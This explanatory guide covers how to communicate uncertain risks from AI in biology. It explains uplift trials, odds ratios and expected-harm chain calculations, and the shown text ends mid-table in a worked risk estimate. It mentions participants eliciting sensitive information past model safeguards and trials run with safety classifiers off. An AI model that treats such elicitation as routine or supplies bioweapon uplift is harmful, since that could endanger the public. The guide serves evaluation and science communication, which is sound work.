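# Communicating uncertain AI-enabled risks in the life sciences to academic and public audiences

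## What has to be communicated, and why it is hard

Biologists use AI to search the literature, plan experiments, predict protein shapes and write new DNA sequences. Some of that help could also let someone start an outbreak deliberately, or make a laboratory accident more likely or more serious. Governments, AI companies and universities have studied these risks since at least 2023 and still disagree about how large they are. Communicating the risks means explaining what a technical finding, such as a test score or trial result, implies about the chance of serious harm, and how far people can rely on that conclusion. Most research on how to do this well comes from older fields, including weather forecasting, climate science and medicine.

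### Two kinds of AI tool

General chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences or genomes, to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* to distinguish them from chat models, expecting the two to change the danger in different ways. A chat model can explain existing knowledge to someone without training, so it may increase the number of people able to do harm. A design tool helps a skilled group more than a beginner and might let that group make something more harmful than nature has produced, so the worst possible harm may become more severe. Sandbrink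 called these risks largely speculative at the time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, says that AI agents (systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) can now run biological tools for a user who types requests in plain language. This blurs the line between kinds of AI, but it still helps to say which kind one means. Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, recommends doing so partly to counter the habit of crediting AI with "near-magical qualities". For example, the claim that "AI can design viruses" rests on work in which researchers used two genome models, Evo and Evo 2, to produce 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen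 that then worked in the laboratory. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* uses the broader label "AI-enabled biological tools" for any AI system built from biological data to support biological work. Counts depend on the label. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, but many of those tools don't design anything.

Chat models and design tools are both dual use, meaning that the same capability can serve good or harmful ends. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). In the best-known demonstration, which comes from chemistry, researchers changed a drug-discovery model's objective from avoiding toxicity to seeking it, and within hours had a list of tens of thousands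 of candidate toxic molecules. Newspaper accounts tend to omit Sundaram's caution that many toxins are already known and that the model ignored practical questions such as stability.

Harm can also be accidental. Specialists use "biosecurity" for preventing deliberate or unauthorised release of harmful agents and "biosafety" for preventing accidents in legitimate research. An estimate of misuse depends on how many people want to cause harm and on their motives, whereas an accident requires only that enough laboratories do risky work and that a procedure fails somewhere. Vetting the users of a chat model may reduce misuse but do almost nothing to prevent accidents. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, signed by more than forty scientists, former officials and company staff, mentions "deliberate or accidental release" near the top, though nearly all its scenarios involve a malicious actor.

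### Three claims that often run together

A headline such as "AI raises the risk of bioweapons" may rest on any of these:

- Capability: a model can do a certain task.
- Uplift: a person can do more harm with the model than with other resources, such as the internet.
- Likelihood: harm is now more probable than it was.

Each needs its own evidence. For capability, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they score AI models. On one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model answered 43.8% of specialised laboratory questions correctly, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own areas. Chan and colleagues point out that this result does not establish that the model could take an experiment from start to finish.

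Measuring uplift requires comparing people who use AI with people who don't. In a 2023 classroom exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots to get worrying information about pandemic pathogens in about an hour, and the story was widely reported. Sandbrink noted that no other group had done the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. In later trials that included such groups, AI produced large gains on some computer-based tasks but no significant gain in the completion of laboratory work by novices, meaning people with little or no laboratory experience.

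The likelihood of harm depends on who wants to cause it, what materials and equipment they can get, and which safeguards stand in their way, none of which a test of a model can measure. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University, makes two points that belong in almost any account: people could cause biological harm before AI tools existed, and an AI design is a digital prediction that can't hurt anyone until someone makes what it describes. Likelihood can rise even without uplift. Sandbrink argued that if AI merely makes a laboratory feat look easier, more groups may try it, and one of them may succeed. Uplift could also be real while the overall likelihood falls, because companies that sell synthetic DNA have become better at screening their orders.

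For this reason Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that a confident answer requires a sound threat model (an account of who would do what and where AI would help them) and a robust way to test it. Public statements often leave out how one step leads to the next. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) summarises a warning from an international group of experts in one sentence that goes from better AI performance at tasks such as pathogen design, to less expertise needed for misuse, to potentially major public health risks. The word "potentially" applies only to the last step, and a reader cannot tell which steps the experts had evidence for.

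### Expected harm, in one sum

The likelihood claim becomes a quantity once damage enters. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times its damage, summed over the outcomes:

expected harm = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + …

Here is an example with invented numbers, for one year in one country.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Small outbreak | 1% | 100 | 1 |
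| Large outbreak | 0.1% | 50,000 | 50 |
| Expected harm | | | 51 deaths |

The figure of 51 deaths a year is an average over a very long run. In this imaginary country, almost 99 years in 100 would have none, and no single year would have 51. Nearly all of the average comes from the rarest row, which is also the row people know least about.

The sum shows why the kind of AI matters. If chat models double the chance of a small outbreak and change nothing else, expected harm rises from 51 to 52. If design tools instead make the large outbreak ten times as deadly, at the same probability, expected harm rises from 51 to 501. An audience therefore learns very little from "AI doubles the risk" unless they also know which row doubled.

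### Chance, ignorance and weak evidence

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, distinguish uncertainty that comes from chance from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Before a coin is tossed, the result is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed but is still hidden under somebody's hand, the result is fixed but unknown. The probability of heads is one half in both cases. But if the person who supplied the coin might be a trickster, the coin could have two heads, so the probability itself is uncertain.

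Whether a large outbreak happens next year depends partly on chance. It is also uncertain whether the probability is 0.1%, rather than 0.01% or 1%, and more research could narrow that range. Most of the dispute about AI and biology concerns this second kind of uncertainty, which is completely hidden when only "0.1%" is reported.

Two more things need separate sentences. The first is how far the true value may lie from the estimate, usually expressed as an interval such as "between 0.01% and 1%". The second is the strength of evidence, meaning how good and how complete the evidence behind the estimate is. The same interval could come from several large studies or from a show of hands at a workshop. Van der Bles and colleagues call the first direct uncertainty and the second indirect uncertainty, and they give a public health example of readers confusing the strength of evidence with the size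 of an effect. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link is similarly convincing for both. Many people took this to mean that bacon is as dangerous as smoking. With AI, people may be more tempted to make the opposite mistake and hear "weak evidence of a large harm" as "evidence of a small harm".

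### Overstating and understating

A statement overstates a risk when it presents the harm as larger, more likely or better established than the evidence supports. It understates the risk when it presents the harm as smaller or less likely, or safety as better established, than the evidence supports. Both are judged by the evidence available when the statement is made, so someone who says on thin evidence that an attack is certain has overstated the risk, even if the attack later happens.

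Leaving out information can be enough to exaggerate a risk or understate it. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which investigators failed to find after the invasion. The official inquiry found no deliberate distortion, but van der Bles and colleagues recount that much of the doubt expressed in the secret assessments was missing from the public document. Before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, the public heard only that the absolute risk was low. That was true, but according to Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, nobody added that the risk was roughly 100 to 1,000 times its normal level for the region.

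Overstating the risk from AI wastes effort, because focusing on AI alone can draw work away from basic gaps in biosecurity, as CSET warns. It can also lead to heavy restrictions that slow useful research, including work on treatments, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* acknowledges. It also reduces trust. In a COVID-19 experiment that Schneider and colleagues describe, people who first read confident figures for vaccine effectiveness lost more trust in government after seeing conflicting information than people who had heard about the uncertainty from the start.

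Understating a risk can mean that necessary precautions are not taken. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security and so make the use of biological weapons more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench a useless measure, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected.

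In the calculation above, a missed catastrophe does more harm than a wasted grant. That is a fair reason to take precautions under uncertainty but a poor one for overstating the evidence, because readers given an inflated figure can no longer make that comparison themselves and will probably discount the next warning.

### Who the audiences are, and what they must decide

Schneider and colleagues distinguish communication that aims to inform, which succeeds when people understand, from communication that aims to persuade, which succeeds when people change what they do. They also remind communicators that the audience "is trying to make decisions". Those decisions vary considerably in this field.

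Scientists who work on the subject decide whether a finding is sound, what to study next, and whether to release a tool or a dataset. Scientists from other disciplines sit on funding panels and ethics committees, and must decide how much weight to give a result that they cannot check themselves. Students have to judge an argument on its merits, and a few will choose a career because of it. Journalists decide whether there is a story and whether to put the main caveat near the top or near the end. Citizens can do almost nothing individually about an AI model that designs proteins, whereas they can leave after a hurricane warning or refuse a drug after reading its leaflet. They instead make political decisions about which rules and spending to support, and whom to believe.

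Persuasion is easiest to defend in an acute emergency, when people have seconds to act, or where the audience has agreed to it. A citizen reading about AI and biology has time to think and usually hasn't agreed to be persuaded, which favours informing them instead. Advocates may still argue for a policy, as NTI does, provided the reader can see that they are doing so.

### Why weather and medicine are easier

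Estimates of the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks can't be tested the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check, over hundreds of such days, whether it rained on about 30% of them. But use of biological weapons has been "extremely rare", in the words of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so there are too few events to test an estimate against. Arguments about the risk therefore rely heavily on a handful of cases. Sandbrink argues that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological programme failed, had gaps in know-how that an AI assistant might have filled. Brent and McKelvey conclude from the case of a Norwegian extremist, who managed difficult chemistry to build a bomb, that experts overrate hands-on skill as a barrier. Both readings are reasonable, although neither case involved AI.

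AI tools also change while people study them. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged, in a report that Sundaram summarises, that the AI tools of the day could not design a new virus. Less than a year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. The earlier judgement was not simply wrong, because a virus of bacteria is a long way from a human pathogen, but anyone still quoting it without its date would mislead. Trials of uplift can also become outdated, since companies may replace the models before the results appear, whereas a ten-year-old trial of a blood-pressure drug still describes the same drug.

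Part of the evidence never reaches the public. Researchers withhold some results as too sensitive, governments classify data on what states do with AI, and developers have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. Laws and treaties stop scientists from testing dangerous tasks directly, so they often test harmless ones that resemble them. Anyone summarising the published evidence therefore cannot be sure whether it overstates or understates the risk.

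The people who know most about the newest models often work for the companies that sell them, and a warning that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous is also a kind of advertisement. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiology writer Katelyn Jetelina asks whether talk of doom is a ploy to raise a company's value before it sells shares, and settles on "somewhere in the middle". MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports both the warnings of AI company heads and the view of quite a few scientists that current safeguards are enough. Those scientists may have interests too, since new restrictions would fall on laboratories like theirs, and van der Bles and colleagues note that people can use doubt as strategically as alarm. An interest does not make a claim false, but it gives the audience a reason to want the speaker's employer named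 alongside the claim.

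## Establish what the technical finding shows

Communicating a finding responsibly starts with reading the study behind it and working out what it can support. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, borrows two questions from the journal clubs where science students critique papers: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? A test can be easier than the task it is meant to represent. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos, for example, could pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in a published protocol may be little use to someone whose own experiment has failed.

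For a study of AI and biology, those two questions break down into six:

1. Who did the researchers test? It could be a model alone, novices using a model, or trained biologists, and a result for one group says little about the others.
2. What did people have to do, and what counted as success? Picking an answer is a different achievement from producing a working sample.
3. What did the comparison group have? Without an internet-only group, a study can't measure uplift.
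4. Which models did people use, from which months, and were the safeguards on?
5. How precise is the result? Find the interval, and count the people who succeeded as well as the people who took part.
6. How far is the task from real harm? List the steps that the study skipped.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 novices around Boston and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.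 Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

In the same month, Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 novices on eight computer-based benchmarks. Ten people, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered written questions and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding problems, each with or without AI. The study reports that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it.

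One study could produce the headline "AI no help to amateur biologists" and the other "AI quadruples amateurs' accuracy". Answering the six questions for each study shows how much they have in common and where they differ.

| | Active Site trial | Scale AI and SecureBio study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields | 57 novices, ten of whom supplied all the human results on six of the eight benchmarks |
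| Task | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Questions and coding problems, up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Success | A physical sample that passes a blind test | A correct answer |
| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; risk ratio 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) | Just over 17% with AI, about 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
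| Steps skipped | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks into one project | All laboratory work |

The word "novice" could also mislead readers into picturing a random member of the public. The Active Site participants had almost no laboratory experience, but they were bright students with time to spare, and those who took a standard reasoning test averaged about 115, where 100 is the norm.

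### What "4.16 times as accurate" means

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 5/95, or 0.053. Novices with AI were right about 17% of the time, so their odds were 17/83, or 0.205. That is about 3.9 times the odds without AI, and the difference from 4.16 comes from rounding in the percentages. The success rate was only 3.4 times as high, so it is correct to call novices with AI "more than three times as accurate" but not "more than four times."

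The gap between the two measures is small here because success was rare, but it grows when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has an odds ratio of 4, although people succeed only 1.6 times as often. When a study reports an odds ratio, it is better to quote the two percentages instead, if they are available. Here they also show, as the ratio does not, that novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong.

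In the same study, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks for which expert scores existed. Scale AI told the public that "years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours". However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half for the same kind of question. The result is still impressive, since novices without AI had just as long and did far worse, but it doesn't show that the novices with AI had acquired anything like an expert's training.

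The other claim is about safeguards. The abstract says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information out of the models, but the body of the paper says only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments. That figure includes participants who never mentioned the safeguards as well as those who found them easy to get past. Anyone who read only the abstract would pass on a stronger claim than Zhang and colleagues' data support.

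### Why both results can be true

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the studies, because their intervals don't overlap. The use of an odds ratio in one and a risk ratio in the other explains little of it, since the two measures are nearly equal at success rates as low as Active Site's. The models don't explain it either, since they came from the same three companies and the same few months. The studies do differ in the work they tested. The computer-based study mostly measured whether people could find an answer, while the trial measured whether they could complete a long piece of work.

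When a project has several stages, a low success rate at any one of them limits the success rate for the whole. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is a product of the chances for each. With AI, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, 16% at assembling DNA and 18% at producing the virus. The product of those rates is about 2%. The actual rate was 5.2%, partly because people who did well at one task tended to do well at the others. Even so, a big improvement in cell growing could do little to raise the overall rate while five in six people failed at DNA assembly.

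People also miss some of what a model can offer. In the Scale AI study, models working alone often beat novices using the same models. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology questions, the models scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and then notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group, who couldn't use it, became more convinced that it would have helped.

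In the computer-based study, AI failed to improve novices' scores on only one benchmark, a long virology problem in several parts. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which may have removed the advantage of using AI to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this exception deserves little weight.

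A fair summary of both studies might be: "In mid-2025, the evidence that AI helped novices was much clearer for answering hard biology questions than for finishing laboratory work."

### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in completion of the core tasks. If AI made no difference, luck alone would give a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759), so the data are compatible with no effect. They are also compatible with large effects in either direction. The interval around the risk ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

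The interval is so wide because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. When the team chose the trial's size, it expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how few did, it later calculated that a trial like this would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

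What the trial rules out depends on whether one looks at the difference between the groups' success rates or the ratio. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That excludes the gain of about 22 points that the team had planned for, at least for these people, tasks and models. It doesn't exclude a doubling, because doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The claim that the trial rules out a large effect is therefore true of the difference but doubtful for the ratio. Someone worried about very many novices, each with a small chance of success, would care about the ratio.

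Because the main result provided so little information, the team later combined all five tasks in the trial (the core three, a warm-up with pipettes and a final measuring task) in one statistical model. The model estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all on such a task was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

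These are the best single estimates to come out of the trial, and they need two warnings. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Pooling also lets a good result on one task support the estimate for another, so AI's apparent help with growing cells raises the estimate for assembling DNA, where the AI group actually did slightly worse. (The number 2.62 is the upper limit of two different intervals, for the main result and for the pooled estimate. This is a coincidence, and an easy way to copy down the wrong one.)

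### Four true sentences

A writer could take any of these sentences from the trial. All are true, and they leave very different impressions.

The sentence "Novices with AI completed the core tasks less often than novices without it" should never appear without the counts, because the difference is one person. On its own, the sentence understates the risk, because readers will conclude that AI hindered the novices.

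The statement "AI gave novices no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks" reports the main outcome the team had chosen in advance, so it is the most defensible of the four. Many readers will still take this to mean that AI doesn't help. The statement needs to come with the confidence interval, or with a plain explanation that the trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling.

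"Among novices who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without, a significant difference." A reader given only this sentence would suppose that AI had helped with the whole project, which overstates the finding. The main results include twelve such tests, and only this one reached significance. When there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will do so by chance. The sentence also leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. With everyone included, the rates were 69% with AI and 55% without, and the difference fell just short of significance. The benefit for growing cells may well be real, since the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

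The sentence "AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task" gives the right central estimate but conveys far too much certainty. It is acceptable if the writer adds the range and explains that the estimate came from a later analysis.

It would be better to write, "In a mid-2025 trial, about 6% of novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI. AI seemed to help with some steps, but the trial was too small to show whether it changed the overall chance of success."

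The step-by-step results can also mislead. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps in the paper, or 16 of 17 in Active Site's public summary, which counts them differently. The people who reach a late step are the same people who passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward and the steps provide much less evidence than 22 independent comparisons would.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

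Some readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down) protects society from amateurs with chatbots. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat logs to see what had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces from a collection before they started lab work. That choice needs no manual skill, and a good model should be able to help with it.

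The original paper recorded 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but only 12 of them finished the task. Judging by the notebooks, the other 44 do not seem to have all failed at the bench, as the paper's count had implied. Many people had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% out of 56.

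Wrong advice from the models explains part of the failure, and the barrier of hands-on skill was lower than it had seemed, though how much lower is uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues give 41% as an upper limit on the success rate, because nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable already. The 41% figure also covers only the AI group, so it helps explain why those people failed but doesn't show how much AI added to what the internet already offered.

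The same analysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly worded questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. It concludes that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice is evidence of what the models can do, and only another trial can show what novices would do with that advice. SecureBio staff also co-wrote the computer-based study, so these two pieces of evidence are less independent than they look.

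People sometimes cite a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory as a sign that AI does help with laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

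"AI tripled the success rate" fits those numbers but would badly misrepresent the study. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four out of five with AI and three out of five with the internet, although the text mentions only one extra success in the internet group, which would make two. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot that was too small for statistical conclusions. Its observations are more useful than its percentages. For example, people using an earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

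In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating hands-on skill as a single obstacle, when it ranges from using a pipette to diagnosing a completely new failure. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while expert judgement takes years. They also point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter a single international competition in engineering living things. The Active Site trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells growing, a task that the team had expected to depend heavily on in-person teaching.

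However, students have teachers and years of practice, so the number of graduates is weak evidence of what someone could manage alone. The Los Alamos team still regards skill, more than knowledge, as the usual barrier for an untrained person. In the Active Site trial, 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though someone else had stocked the laboratory. The disagreement is about which skills a harmful project would require, and public material shouldn't try to settle that in detail.

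Evidence that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills quickly from videos and practice can't be used as evidence of uplift from AI. If the skills are that easy to learn, the danger without AI is greater than people thought, but AI has less to add.

### Novices may be the wrong people to test

A literature review from mid-2026 found 11 trials that compared people with and without AI on biological tasks. None tested experienced biologists in a laboratory. According to the review, this is the most important gap because experts may need very little help to become dangerous, while novices need an enormous amount. Experts also ask sharper questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer.

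Written exercises provide some evidence that AI improves performance on biology tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to AI raised the accuracy of biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, biologists with doctoral-level training planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, but none of the plans was fully workable.

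Against the argument, there are vastly more novices than experts, and someone who already knows how to do something has less to gain from being told how. The case is unproven either way and will take a long time to settle. METR (2026), an article written for the AI-testing organisation by one of the Active Site trial's authors, calls for expert trials to begin now but expects them to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight.

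Communicators should therefore never restate "novices gained little" as "AI adds little risk". The same literature review also shows the danger of relying on summaries, because it reports that neither group in the Active Site trial completed all the core tasks, when nine people did.

### Old models, new readers

Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR. Participants got access to two of the newer models, but only in the last weeks. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the final session, and the reanalysis followed in November. These delays are understandable, given that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR suggests running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks in between.

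A trial's results describe the models and users of its time, and some become outdated faster than others. A finding that AI failed to help holds only for the models studied, and the next release may overturn it. A finding that AI did help usually holds for longer, because newer models tend to be at least as capable, unless developers have since added safeguards that block the help. Users' skill also changes. All the Active Site participants had a four-hour introduction to using such models before the trial, in addition to what they had learned on their own, and novices in later years may be much better at using them.

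The simplest way to keep a result from going out of date is to report it in the past tense and give the date of the models in the same sentence. "AI does not help novices" may already be false, so it is safer to write "AI did not measurably help novices in mid-2025", which will still be true in ten years.

### A record to carry forward

It is worth writing the answers to the six questions on a single page before drafting anything, and taking the numbers in every later document from that page. Here is a completed record for the Active Site trial.

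| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding in one sentence | In mid-2025, about 6% of novices completed three core laboratory tasks whether or not they had AI, and the trial was too small to show whether AI changed that chance. |
| Source | Hong and colleagues, 18 February 2026. Randomised trial, with its main outcome registered in advance. |
| Kind of claim | Uplift for novices in a laboratory. It does not measure the likelihood of an attack. |
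| People | 153 adults near Boston, 81% of them undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. |
| Comparison | Internet with AI against internet without AI. |
| Dates of the models | 26 June to 22 August 2025. OpenAI's o3 and related models, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 series; GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August. Safety classifiers off. |
| Main result | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without. Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). Difference −1.4 percentage points (−9.9 to +6.9). |
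| Later estimate | 1.42 times the chance of success on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62), from an analysis chosen after the results were in. |
| Strength of evidence | Careful design and blind assessment, but one trial with nine successes. |
| Easier than real life | Stocked laboratory, separate and partly simplified tasks, harmless materials. |
| Harder than real life | Eight weeks only, no study outside sessions, no help from other people. |
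| Evidence since | Rodriguez and colleagues, 6 November 2026: wrong AI advice explains part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. |
| Evidence that seems to conflict | Zhang and colleagues: accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, on computer-based tasks only. |
| Interests | Funders include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. It advised on the design but had no authority over it. |
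| Not supported | "AI cannot help amateurs." "AI hinders amateurs." Any statement about experts or about current models. |
| Check before each use | Has anyone published a laboratory trial with newer models? |

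## Turn the finding into a statement of expected harm

The record for the Active Site trial stops at a success rate in a laboratory. To get from there to a number of deaths, an analyst needs at least three more figures, and the trial measured none of them: how many people could make an attempt, how many of them would, and how much damage a success would do. The usual method is to multiply all four:

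expected harm per year = possible actors × share who try in a year × share who succeed × damage per success

In an invented example, 10 million people have the education and money to attempt an attack, and one in 10 million tries each year, so there is one attempt a year. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a success kills 50,000 people, expected harm is 50 deaths a year. An AI system that doubles the success rate and changes nothing else raises this to 100. If the system also makes an attempt look more worthwhile, so that twice as many people try, expected harm rises to 200 deaths a year.

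Specialists call this a chain model, because harm follows only if every step happens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides the chance of success into stages and requires each stage's probability to be estimated as if all earlier stages had succeeded. Some stages can be completed in more than one way. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%, because there is an 81% chance that both fail. A model with only one of the routes would understate the risk.

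A calculation of expected harm can produce an impressive number even when it leaves out a necessary step. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) took the marks out of ten that experts had given to written answers in OpenAI's 2024 trial and treated them as probabilities of success at five steps. Multiplying these probabilities by an assumed 100,000 deaths per successful attack gave 500 expected deaths per attempt without AI and 1,700 with it. Walsh offers this as a notional exercise, and nobody should quote it as anything more. Six marks out of ten for a written plan doesn't mean a 60% chance of carrying it out, and the differences between scores with and without AI in OpenAI's trial weren't statistically significant. The calculation also leaves out how often anyone attempts an attack. With one attempt a century, the 1,200 extra deaths would average 12 a year.

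### GovAI's calculation

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, works through the whole chain from AI capability to expected deaths for one kind of attack. In this attack, a lone individual or a group of up to five, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The report considers a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, the system enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. It also helps such people write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that this system would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

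These are the central estimates for the baseline, before any such AI exists, with the products worked out.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
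| People who could do both | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Attempts per million such people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Successful releases per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0081 releases a year, or about one every 120 years. Righetti estimates that 20% of releases would grow into an epidemic, which gives an annual probability of 0.16%. The published 0.15% differs slightly because it comes from 100,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

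The AI scenario changes several inputs at once. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success goes from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Twice as many science graduates try | 0.82% |
| Other people's laboratory success goes from 0.1% to 1%, and twice as many try | 1.0% |
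| Biology PhDs' laboratory success goes from 20% to 40% | 1.1% |

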